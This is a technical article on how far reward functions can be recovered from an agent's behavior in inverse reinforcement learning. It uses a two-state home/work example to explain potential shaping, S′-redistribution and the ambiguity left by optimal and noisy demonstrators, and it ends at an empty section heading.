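# Identifiability of Reward Functions from Behavior

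## Reward functions, behavior and the meaning of identifiability

A reward function assigns a number to each step of behavior. Engineers use reward functions to train machines, and economists use much the same idea, called utility, to explain people's choices. In both cases, behavior normally follows from the reward. The identifiability problem is to determine how much of the reward function an observer can recover by working backward from behavior, perhaps from an unlimited amount of it.

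A reward function can almost never be fully identified from behavior. Many different rewards can fit a machine's behavior, just as people can do the same thing for different reasons. The observer still has to work out exactly which rewards fit, and whether the differences between them matter for what the observer wants to do next.

### Decision processes and a two-state example

The usual setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a world that may respond partly by chance. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics p(s′|s,a), a reward function and a discount factor γ. The dynamics give the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. A policy π(a|s) gives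 the probability of each action in each state.

Some authors write the reward as r(s,a), a number for each state and action, and others as R(s,a,s′), which also depends on the next state. For fixed dynamics the choice hardly matters, because averaging R over the possible next states gives an r that ranks policies in the same way. But this average depends on the transition probabilities, so the two are equivalent only under those dynamics, as Skalse (2025) points out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

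The return of a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) is its discounted sum of rewards:

G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + …

The value function V(s) of a policy is the return that an agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows the policy. The Q-function Q(s,a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy only after that. An optimal policy makes V as large as possible in every state. Its value function and Q-function, written V⋆ and Q⋆, satisfy a pair of equations named after Richard Bellman:

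Q⋆(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′), summing over next states s′

V⋆(s) = the largest of the Q⋆(s,a) over the actions a

A simple example has two states, "home" and "work", and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying always keeps the agent in its current state, and moving always takes it to the other one. The discount factor γ is 0.9. The reward is 1 for staying at work and 0 for everything else.

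Staying at work gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent at work, so V⋆(work) = 1 + 0.9 × V⋆(work), which gives V⋆(work) = 10. From home, the best plan is to move to work, which gives no reward on that step, so V⋆(home) = 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the agent instead stays at home or leaves work for one step and behaves optimally afterwards, the value falls only to 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

A variant of this world will help show what happens when conditions change. In the swapped variant, the two actions trade effects at home, so "stay" takes the agent to work and "move" keeps it at home. The actions at work behave as before, and the reward is the same.

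| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q⋆ | Next state, swapped | Q⋆, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 0 | home | 8.1 | work | 9 |
| home | move | 0 | work | 9 | home | 8.1 |
| work | stay | 1 | work | 10 | work | 10 |
| work | move | 0 | home | 8.1 | home | 8.1 |

The two states are still worth 9 and 10, but the best action at home has switched. An agent that had only memorized "move at home, stay at work" would now remain at home forever and earn nothing.

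### Working backward from behavior

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods that let a machine find a good policy by trial and error, given a reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations of behavior. It is useful because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score with a reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the example of scrambling an egg, which has no obvious reward function. The largest published application they know of is in Google Maps, where researchers used 110 million trips to fit a model of travelers' route preferences with 360 million parameters. Recommendations based on the model improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent.

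Demonstrations are only one source of evidence. In learning from comparisons, a person looks at two trajectories and picks the better one, again and again, and an algorithm looks for a reward that accounts for the picks. The common assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option is the logistic function of the difference in reward. For whole trajectories, the difference is between their returns G₁ and G₂:

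P(second preferred to first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₂ − G₁)))

Here β is a positive number that sets how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. The person chooses almost at random between trajectories with nearly equal returns, and rarely picks the worse one when the gap in return is large.

Suppose an observer watches the agent in the two-state world, sees it move from home and stay at work, and assumes that it behaves optimally. The observer then proposes that every action in every state has a reward of 5. Under this reward, all policies have the same return, 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so all of them are optimal, including the observed one. The proposed reward would therefore fit any behavior the observer might have seen.

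This difficulty has been known since the field began. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the general question to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether the coefficients of a quadratic cost could be recovered from optimal control decisions. They credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with observing that building a reward from observed states and actions is an ill-posed problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that make a given policy optimal and called its size "degeneracy". They proposed a heuristic for choosing among these rewards, which is to pick one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This rules out the constant reward but adds no evidence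 that the chosen reward is the true one.

Nor is the constant reward the only impostor. One can pay the agent 1 for whatever it was seen to do in each state and 0 for anything else. In the two-state world this "pay-as-seen" reward gives 1 for moving from home as well as 1 for staying at work, and the observed policy is now the only optimal one. (Cao and colleagues allow the payments to be any positive numbers, which is too generous. If moving from home paid 100 and staying at work paid 0.1, the agent would do better to shuttle back and forth. Equal payments always work.)

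### Two models of a noisy demonstrator

An IRL algorithm has to assume some relation between the reward and the behavior, which Skalse calls a behavioral model. Optimality is the simplest model, but it is unrealistic for people, who make mistakes. Most alternatives in use assume one of two noisy policies.

The Boltzmann-rational policy chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their optimal value times an inverse temperature β:

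π(a|s) = exp(β Q⋆(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s,a′)), summing over all actions a′

Suboptimal actions always have positive probability, but the worse an action is, the less probable it is. As β grows, the policy approaches an optimal one.

The maximum causal entropy (MCE) policy starts from a different objective. It maximizes the expected value of

Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ,aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ), summing over the steps t

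where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how random the choice of action is, and α > 0 is the weight of the bonus for randomness. The solution has the same exponential form, with 1/α in the place of β and a "soft" Q-function in the place of Q⋆:

π(a|s) = exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a′)/α)

Q_soft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = α log Σ exp(Q_soft(s,a)/α)

The last line replaces the maximum in Bellman's equation with a smoothed version. An agent might behave this way if it expects to make occasional mistakes, since it then has reason to avoid plans that are sensitive to them. Skalse gives the example of a traveler who takes a direct train instead of a slightly faster route with several connections, because the faster plan fails if one thing goes wrong.

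The two policies have similar formulas but differ in what they assume about future behavior. The Boltzmann-rational agent can err in its current choice but evaluates its options using Q⋆, which assumes optimal behavior from the next step on. The MCE agent's values account for its own later randomness. In the two-state world with β = α = 1, the Boltzmann-rational agent moves from home with probability 0.71 and stays at work with probability 0.87, while the MCE agent does so with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.84. For the MCE agent, being at work is worth only about 0.76 more than being at home, compared with 1 for an optimal agent, partly because its values include the chance that it will later leave work.

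Either model rules out the constant reward. If every action earned the same reward, a noisy agent would choose "stay" and "move" with equal probability, and these agents do not.

### More data does not settle it

More observations remove only some of the remaining doubt. Cao and colleagues divide the task into two parts. The first is to estimate the policy, which an observer can do by counting the fraction of visits to a state in which the agent chose a given action. This fraction converges to the true probability as long as the agent keeps returning to every state. The dynamics can be estimated the same way. The second part is to infer the reward from a policy that the observer knows exactly, and more visits don't help with that.

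The two-state world has four rewards, one for each pair of state and action, but two probabilities describe the whole policy (the chance of moving from home and the chance of staying at work), so the policy cannot determine all four rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes non-identifiability to the model rather than to any particular estimator. Rawat and Rust treat identification as the question of whether the map from rewards, dynamics and discount factor to behavior has an inverse, which it does not without further restrictions.

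Misspecification is a separate problem that arises when the assumed behavioral model is wrong, for instance when an algorithm built for Boltzmann-rational agents receives data from people who procrastinate. An observer can then infer the wrong reward even with unlimited data and a single reward that fits best.

### Equivalence classes and what a use can tolerate

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) gave these ideas a common form in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would produce in unlimited supply. For demonstrations by an optimal agent, f(R) could be the set of optimal policies under R. For noisy comparisons, f(R) is a table giving, for every pair of trajectories, the probability that a person prefers one to the other.

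If R is the true reward, the observer learns f(R). A sensible algorithm will settle on some reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R), but the data give no basis for choosing among such rewards. So f sorts rewards into equivalence classes, with two rewards in the same class exactly when they produce the same data. Researchers usually describe these classes by the transformations that turn one member into another. A data source makes the reward identifiable up to a set of transformations T when unlimited data determine the reward except for transformations in T. Many such sets include potential shaping, which adjusts the reward using a number assigned to each state.

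The other half of the framework concerns what the reward is for. Let g be the function that takes a reward and returns the answer somebody needs, say an optimal policy in a certain environment. The use g tolerates the ambiguity of the data source f if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂), for all rewards R₁ and R₂.

In words, all the rewards in a class give the same answer, so it does no harm to learn the wrong one.

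In the two-state world, the ambiguity between two rewards is harmless for one use and harmful for another. If the data are optimal behavior in the original world, the true reward and the pay-as-seen reward belong to one class, since each has "move at home, stay at work" as its only optimal policy. Either reward can therefore be used to find an optimal policy for that world, but the two lead to different policies in the swapped variant. Under the true reward, the agent presses "stay" at home to go to work. Under the pay-as-seen reward, it remains at home, because pressing "move" there gives a reward of 1 each time and leaves it at home, for a total of 10, while going to work first would give only 9. Its true return is then 0 when 9 was available, a regret of 9. Observing the agent in the original world, for however long, could not have revealed this problem.

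Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of economic forecasting models. Lucas argued that patterns in past behavior reflect the conditions under which people made their choices, so a change of policy will alter the patterns. Similarly, any reward that fits an agent's observed behavior is enough to imitate the agent in the same environment, but predicting what it will do in a different environment may require the agent's true reward.

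The definition also orders data sources by how ambiguous they are. If g(R) can be computed from f(R), then g is at least as ambiguous as f, because any two rewards with the same f also have the same g. For example, the Boltzmann-rational policy is computed from Q⋆, so it is at least as ambiguous as Q⋆. A researcher who has shown that Q⋆ is too ambiguous for some purpose therefore does not need to examine each policy computed from it.

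All this assumes unlimited data and a correct behavioral model. The test also gives only a yes or a no, which is the main complaint of Lazzati and Metelli (2025) in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A class of rewards fails whether its members disagree slightly or greatly. They propose attaching a loss to each use and choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case loss over all the rewards that fit the data. The size of that loss measures how uninformative the data are for that use.

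Their demonstration is a small simulation in which a fictional Alice attaches values of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 to three items. The task is to estimate how strongly she prefers one policy to another, and the true answer is 0.39. Six pieces of feedback, a mixture of demonstrations and comparisons, are consistent with a set of rewards that give answers from −0.62 to 1.02, so the data do not settle which policy she prefers. The guess with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be off by at most 0.82. An algorithm that picked an arbitrary reward from the set, as most existing methods do, could be off by twice that. Further feedback would narrow the range only if it ruled out some of the remaining rewards, so asking Alice the same six questions again would not help.

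## Changes to a reward that leave optimal behavior the same

A few changes to the reward account for nearly all the equivalence classes in the literature. Some preserve optimal behavior in any environment, and others do so only under particular dynamics or for a particular reward.

### Scaling, shifting and stretching

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number c multiplies every return by c, so the ranking of policies by expected return stays the same. If the reward for staying at work is 2 instead of 1, V⋆(work) rises from 10 to 20 and V⋆(home) from 9 to 18, but the same actions remain optimal. The number c must be positive because multiplying by zero would make all policies equally good, and multiplying by a negative number would reverse their ranking.

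Adding a constant c to every reward leaves optimal behavior the same if all trajectories are equally long, because every return changes by the same amount. For infinite trajectories with discount factor γ < 1, that amount is c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). If trajectories differ in length, the best policy can change. Suppose an agent in a maze gets a reward of −1 per step until it gets out, which ends the trajectory. Adding 2 to each reward makes it +1 per step, and the best policy is then never to leave.

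Economists can often apply any increasing function to utilities, because a one-off choice depends only on which option ranks highest. Doing the same to rewards can change optimal behavior, because an agent adds rewards up over time. Suppose one plan gives a reward of 2 now and 2 on the next step, and another gives 3 now and nothing later. With γ = 0.9, the first plan is better, with a value of 3.8 against 3. Cubing the rewards keeps their order and leaves zero at zero, but the second plan is now better, with a value of 27 against 15.2. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change a zero-preserving monotonic transformation. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant is the special case that always preserves optimal behavior.

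### Potential shaping

The best-known change came out of attempts to make machines learn faster. In his lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recalls a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. With a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward and a step back give a total reward of 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat this forever.

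Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, solved this problem by giving each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and paying the agent for changes in potential:

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, a step forward adds 3 to the reward and a step back subtracts 3. These changes cancel, so going forward and back still gives a total reward of −2.

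The proof is a telescoping sum. Over a trajectory that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to zero as T grows, and

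G′ = G − Φ(s₀)

Every return changes by an amount that depends only on the trajectory's starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so the same behavior remains optimal. The argument does not use the transition probabilities, so it holds under any dynamics.

In the two-state world, let Φ(home) = 0 and Φ(work) = 10. The rewards look quite different afterwards:

| State | Action | Old reward | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | New reward | Old Q⋆ | New Q⋆ |
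|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| home | move | 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| work | stay | 1 | 9 − 10 = −1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| work | move | 0 | 0 − 10 = −10 | −10 | 8.1 | −1.9 |

Staying at work, the only action that used to give a reward, now gives none. Moving from home to work gives a reward of 9, and moving back home gives −10. The best policy is still to move from home to work and stay there. An agent that shuttles between the two states receives 9, then −10, then 9 again, and so on. After discounting, these rewards sum to 9 − 9 + 7.29 − 7.29 + … = 0, the same total as under the old reward.

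Adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends is also potential shaping, with the same potential in every state. For example, setting Φ to −50 everywhere adds 5 to each reward when γ = 0.9. If Φ has the same value in every possible starting state, all returns shift by the same amount, which matters when a person compares trajectories with different starting points.

The value function and Q-function of every policy also fall by Φ(s), so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal by the same margin. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for MCE agents in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*. An MCE agent's soft Q-function falls by Φ(s) for every action in a state, so the drop cancels out of the formula for the policy.

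Shaping can still make an optimal policy much easier to find. If Φ equals V⋆, which is 9 at home and 10 at work, the four rewards in the table become −0.9, 0, 0 and −1.9. Each correct action then earns a reward of 0 and each mistake an immediate negative reward, so the agent no longer needs to look ahead. V⋆ is usually unknown in advance, but a rough estimate may be enough. In one test, Ng and colleagues used a grid where every step had a reward of −1 and an attempted move succeeded 80 percent of the time. They estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal, divided by 0.8. Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial Q-values come from the potential.

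### Tasks that end

When an episode stops after N steps, the telescoping sum leaves a term γᴺΦ(s_N). The agent can influence this term because its actions affect where and when the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should prefer the second. If their potentials are 1000 and 10, and the agent starts one step away in a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ. The agent then chooses the wrong final state whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

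The same thing happens if the two-state world ends after one step from home. Both actions then have a true reward of 0, but the shaped reward for moving is 9.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, even if it stops only because time has run out. A state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Ng and colleagues had left the shaping reward undefined at goal states, where the agent takes no more actions. Grześ objects that the goal's potential still affects the reward for the step that reaches it. With γ = 1, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach a state that the agent cannot leave and where it receives no further reward, and that this state have zero potential.

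### Why other additions are unsafe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose a designer adds a term F(s,a,s′) to the reward without knowing the dynamics or the original reward. Unless F has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), adding it changes the optimal policy in some environment.

To see why, imagine two endless trajectories from the same state, one of which collects d more than the other from F. One can then construct an environment in which the agent must choose between them, with a true reward that favors the other trajectory by d/2. Adding F reverses the choice. A safe F must therefore give the same total along every trajectory from a given state s. Call this total −Φ(s). A trajectory that begins by going from s to s′ collects F(s,a,s′) on that step and γ times the total for s′ afterwards, so

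−Φ(s) = F(s,a,s′) − γΦ(s′)

and rearranging gives F(s,a,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare such terms to conservative forces in physics, for which the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. They also strengthen the converse by showing that potential shaping is still the only addition guaranteed to preserve optimal behavior when designers know more about the environment. The original proof allows for environments in which the agent might jump from any state to any other, but designers can usually rule some of these jumps out. In a grid world, for instance, they may not know where the walls are but know that the agent cannot jump between distant cells. The stronger result requires that whenever two different next states are possible from a state, different actions could lead to them. The two-state world satisfies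 this condition even with its dynamics completely fixed.

The converse, however, covers only additions that must be safe for every true reward. For one particular reward, other additions may also be harmless. For example, the pay-as-seen reward equals the true reward plus a bonus of 1 for moving from home. This bonus is not a potential difference, because a shuttling agent, like the cyclist, collects it on every round trip and never gives it back. But it is too small to change the optimal policy here. Staying at work is worth 10, while an agent at work could get only about 4.7 by shuttling. If staying at work gave a reward of 0.4, it would be worth 4, and the same bonus would change the optimal policy. Adamczyk and colleagues leave out this qualification when they summarize the 1999 result as a description of all the rewards with the same optimal policies.

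### Changes that average out or never come up

The remaining changes rely on knowing the dynamics. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average:

Σ p(s′|s,a) R₁(s,a,s′) = Σ p(s′|s,a) R₂(s,a,s′), for every s and a

Suppose that moving from home succeeds 80 percent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent at home, and that the true reward is 0 in both cases. A reward of 1 for arriving and −4 for failing has the same average, since 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Expected returns depend only on this average, so they stay the same for every policy. The returns of individual trajectories do change, with lucky ones higher than before and unlucky ones lower. Potential shaping, by contrast, shifts the returns of all trajectories from a given state by the same amount. The new reward also averages 0 only if the success rate is 80 percent. If the rate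 fell to 50 percent, the average would be −1.5.

An outcome with probability zero contributes nothing to the average, so S′-redistribution can give it any reward. In the original two-state world, where both actions are certain to succeed, R(home, stay, work) could be a million. Changing the rewards of impossible outcomes is the only kind of S′-redistribution possible in that world.

Rewards in states the agent can never reach can also change without affecting optimal behavior from the starting states. If the world had a third state, "holiday", that the agent could neither start in nor enter, the rewards for acting there could not affect any return the agent might earn. They could still change which action would be best on holiday, so a policy that was optimal in every state might no longer be.

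### The full set

All the rewards that share their optimal policies in a given environment fit one description. Skalse and colleagues say that R₂ comes from R₁ by an optimality-preserving transformation if there is a function Ψ of the state such that

Σ p(s′|s,a) (R₂(s,a,s′) + γΨ(s′)) ≤ Ψ(s), for every s and a

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. This is Bellman's equation for the new reward, with Ψ as the optimal value function. The equation has only one solution, so Ψ must be V⋆ for R₂, and the actions that attain equality are the optimal ones. Conversely, if the two rewards have the same optimal actions, the new V⋆ can serve as Ψ.

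The definition doubles as a recipe. Choose any value for each state, set the reward of each optimal action so that the equation balances, and give every other action anything lower than its balancing reward. In the two-state world this means

- r(home, move) = Ψ(home) − 0.9 Ψ(work)
- r(work, stay) = 0.1 Ψ(work)
- r(home, stay) < 0.1 Ψ(home)
- r(work, move) < Ψ(work) − 0.9 Ψ(home)

The true reward corresponds to values of 9 and 10 for home and work, the shaped reward to 9 and 0, and the pay-as-seen reward to 10 and 10. The two inequalities only set limits, so the penalty for leaving work can exceed its limit slightly or by a million without changing the optimal policy.

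### Keeping the ranking of all policies

That freedom affects how a reward ranks suboptimal policies. Suppose two agents start at home. The shuttler moves back and forth between home and work, while the procrastinator leaves home on only one step in twenty but stays at work once it arrives. Under the true reward, the shuttler's return is 0 and the procrastinator's expected return is about 3.1. Under the pay-as-seen reward, the shuttler gets about 5.3 and the procrastinator about 3.4, so the order is reversed even though both rewards have the same optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues note that this can matter in practice, because learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy and the reward is then used to compare imperfect ones.

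Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that when the agent can reach every state, two rewards rank all policies the same way if and only if one comes from the other by some combination of potential shaping, S′-redistribution and positive scaling.

The proof is geometric. A policy's expected return is a weighted sum of the rewards r(s,a), where each weight is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to take action a in state s. With |S| states and |A| actions, the |S||A| weights must satisfy |S| equations, because the discounted visits to each state must match the discounted arrivals there. This leaves |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and the policies fill a solid region of that space. In the two-state world, the region is two-dimensional and a reward is like a steady slope across it, with policies of equal return on parallel contour lines.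 Two rewards that rank every policy the same way must have the same contour lines and the same uphill direction, so they can differ only in steepness and overall height. Scaling accounts for the difference in steepness. A change in height gives every policy the same extra return, and only potential shaping and S′-redistribution do that.

The shaped example uses a potential that gives zero reward for staying in either state. Any reward for this world can be shaped the same way, which makes rewards easy to compare. Only the rewards for moving from home and from work remain, and the ranking depends only on their signs and ratio. These are 9 and −10 for the true reward, and 10 and −10 for the pay-as-seen reward. Neither pair is a multiple of the other, so the rankings must differ somewhere.

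Skalse proves that every environment, except those with just one state and two actions, has pairs of rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank policies differently. However, Jenner and colleagues show that a term added to the reward preserves the optimal policies whatever the true reward is if and only if it preserves the whole ranking of policies whatever the true reward is.

The classes nest as follows, for a fixed environment and an endless task:

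| Change | Special case of | Keeps the ranking? | Safe under any dynamics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant shift | potential shaping | yes | yes |
| Potential shaping | optimality-preserving | yes | yes |
| Positive scaling | optimality-preserving | yes | yes |
| Change on impossible transitions | S′-redistribution | yes | no |
| S′-redistribution | optimality-preserving | yes | no |
| Change in unreachable states | none of the others | yes, from the starting states | no |
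| Optimality-preserving | – | not always | no |

### Rewards without the next state

Writing rewards as r(s,a) rules out S′-redistribution, because there is no separate value for each next state to adjust. The reward classes look smaller, but only because this notation assumes that the true reward does not depend on the next state, which may not be justified. A similar ambiguity arises if rewards are random, since expected returns depend only on the mean of each reward.

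Potential shaping survives in an altered form. The next state no longer appears in the formula, so an average has to take its place:

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When moving from home always succeeds, this gives 9. With an 80 percent chance of success, it gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2. The transition probabilities are now part of the reward, so the guarantee no longer extends to other dynamics. If the swapped variant kept the 9 for pressing "move" at home, the agent would earn it repeatedly without ever going to work. The same shaping written as R(s,a,s′) rewards arriving at work, whichever action leads there.

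If the reward can depend only on the state, even fewer shaping changes are possible. In the two-state world, the shaping term would have to be the same for staying and moving, which requires Φ(home) = Φ(work). Shaping can then only add the same constant to the reward in both states.

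## What optimal and noisy demonstrations reveal

An optimal agent shows an observer which action is best in each state. An agent that makes mistakes less often the more reward they lose also shows how much worse the other actions are. In the two-state world, optimal behavior gives the observer two inequalities in the four unknown rewards, while this kind of noisy behavior gives two equations.

### Inequalities from an optimal agent

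Ng and Russell considered rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that always takes the same action π(s) in state s. For any candidate reward, the value function of the observed policy solves the linear equations V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′). The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better states on average:

Σ p(s′|s,π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), for every s and a

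V is linear in the rewards, so these inequalities are too. In the two-state world, V(work) = 10 r(work) and V(home) = r(home) + 9 r(work), and both inequalities reduce to r(work) ≥ r(home). An observer who is sure that the reward depends only on the state learns only that work is at least as good as home.

If the reward can also depend on the action, the immediate rewards enter the comparison and the conditions become

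- r(home, stay) ≤ 0.1 r(home, move) + 0.9 r(work, stay)
- r(work, move) ≤ 1.9 r(work, stay) − 0.9 r(home, move)

The true reward satisfies the inequalities strictly (0 ≤ 0.9 and 0 ≤ 1.9), and the constant reward satisfies them with equality. The solutions form a cone in four dimensions, so the observer cannot determine any of the four numbers, or even an exact relation between them.

Whether the constant reward belongs in the cone depends on how the agent breaks ties. An agent that picks just one of several equally good actions might show the observed behavior even if the reward were constant. Skalse and colleagues consider an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability. Under a constant reward, this agent would sometimes leave work, so if it never does, both inequalities are strict. They prove that this agent's policy identifies the reward up to optimality-preserving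 transformations. An observer who only wants an optimal policy for the same environment can tolerate exactly this much ambiguity.

The observer may not even know the whole policy, because an optimal agent visits only some of the states. If the agent starts at work and never leaves, the observer never sees what it would do at home. The rewards at home could then be almost anything, as long as the reward for leaving work is low enough to keep the agent there. For example, if staying at home gave 100 per step, home would be worth 1,000, but the agent would still stay at work if the reward for moving were below −890. This problem does not arise with noisy agents that sometimes take every action, since they eventually visit every state they can reach.

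### Equations from a noisy agent

If the reward for staying at work rises from 1 to 2, an optimal agent does not change its behavior. For an MCE agent with a randomness bonus of weight 1, the probability of staying at work rises from 0.84 to 0.98, and the probability of moving from home rises from 0.67 to 0.84.

To find out exactly what these probabilities reveal, write λ for the weight of the bonus (α in the earlier formulas). The denominator in the formula for the MCE policy equals exp(V_soft(s)/λ), so

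π(a|s) = exp((Q_soft(s,a) − V_soft(s)) / λ)

Taking logarithms and replacing Q_soft by its definition gives

λ log π(a|s) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′) − V_soft(s)

which rearranges to

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V_soft(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V_soft(s′)

The observer knows the policy, the dynamics, γ and λ, but not V_soft. Cao and colleagues proved that behavior does not constrain V_soft. If we replace V_soft(s) with any number v(s) for each state, the resulting reward will produce exactly the observed policy.

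For a reward built this way, r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The smoothed maximum of this over the actions is v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities sum to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equation. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that each pass through this equation shrinks the largest gap between two candidate solutions to at most γ times its size, so the equation has only one solution. Hence V_soft = v, and the formula for the policy gives π.

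A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are nk rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n free, one per state. A world with 100 states and 4 actions has 400 rewards, and unlimited demonstrations leave 100 degrees of freedom. Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, and the potential is the difference between their value functions. If the reward also depends on the next state, S′-redistribution adds to the freedom. (Econometricians had proved the equivalent result for their own models in 2002, and Cao and colleagues also show that a second, sufficiently different environment can remove all of the freedom except a constant.)

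In the two-state world with λ = 1, the soft values are 10.94 for home and 11.70 for work. They exceed the optimal values of 9 and 10 because they include the bonus for randomness. With these values, the formula recovers the true reward:

| State | Action | π | log π | v(s) − 0.9 v(s′) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | 0.335 | −1.09 | 1.09 | 0 |
| home | move | 0.665 | −0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
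| work | stay | 0.844 | −0.17 | 1.17 | 1 |
| work | move | 0.156 | −1.86 | 1.86 | 0 |

An observer who did not know the values could just as well set v to 0 everywhere. The reward is then log π, shown in the fourth column of the table, and it fits the behavior perfectly. Every reward is negative, with the smallest penalty for staying at work and the largest for leaving.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of reward myopic. Every state has a soft value of 0 under any dynamics, so the agent has no reason to look ahead. In the swapped variant, an MCE agent with log π as its reward would still press "move" at home with probability 0.67, although "move" now keeps it there. With the true reward, it would press "stay" with that probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that fitting rewards of the form λ log π is equivalent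 to behavioral cloning, which fits the policy directly by maximum likelihood. An IRL algorithm with no restrictions on the reward can therefore return a copy of the behavior expressed as a reward.

### The same freedom for Boltzmann-rational agents

For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the ratio of two action probabilities gives the difference between their optimal values:

Q⋆(s,a) − Q⋆(s,b) = (1/β) log(π(a|s) / π(b|s))

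Comparing each action with the most probable one gives its advantage, A⋆(s,a) = Q⋆(s,a) − V⋆(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for worse ones. Bellman's equation then becomes

r(s,a) = A⋆(s,a) + V⋆(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V⋆(s′)

Again, any function v can replace V⋆, because the largest advantage in each state is 0. The largest value of A⋆(s,a) + v(s) is therefore v(s), so v solves Bellman's equation. Accordingly, Skalse and colleagues proved that Boltzmann-rational and MCE policies both identify the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.

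The observer's choice between the two models still matters, because the same policy implies a different class of rewards under each. Suppose an observer mistakes the MCE agent in the table for a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 1. The probabilities then imply that staying at home is 0.69 worse than moving, and that leaving work is 1.69 worse than staying. Up to shaping, this corresponds to a reward of 0.79 for staying at work and a penalty of 0.21 for each move from home. The true reward contains no such penalty. The observer infers one because the agent goes to work less reliably than a Boltzmann-rational agent with the true reward would.

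### Why some mistakes carry information and others do not

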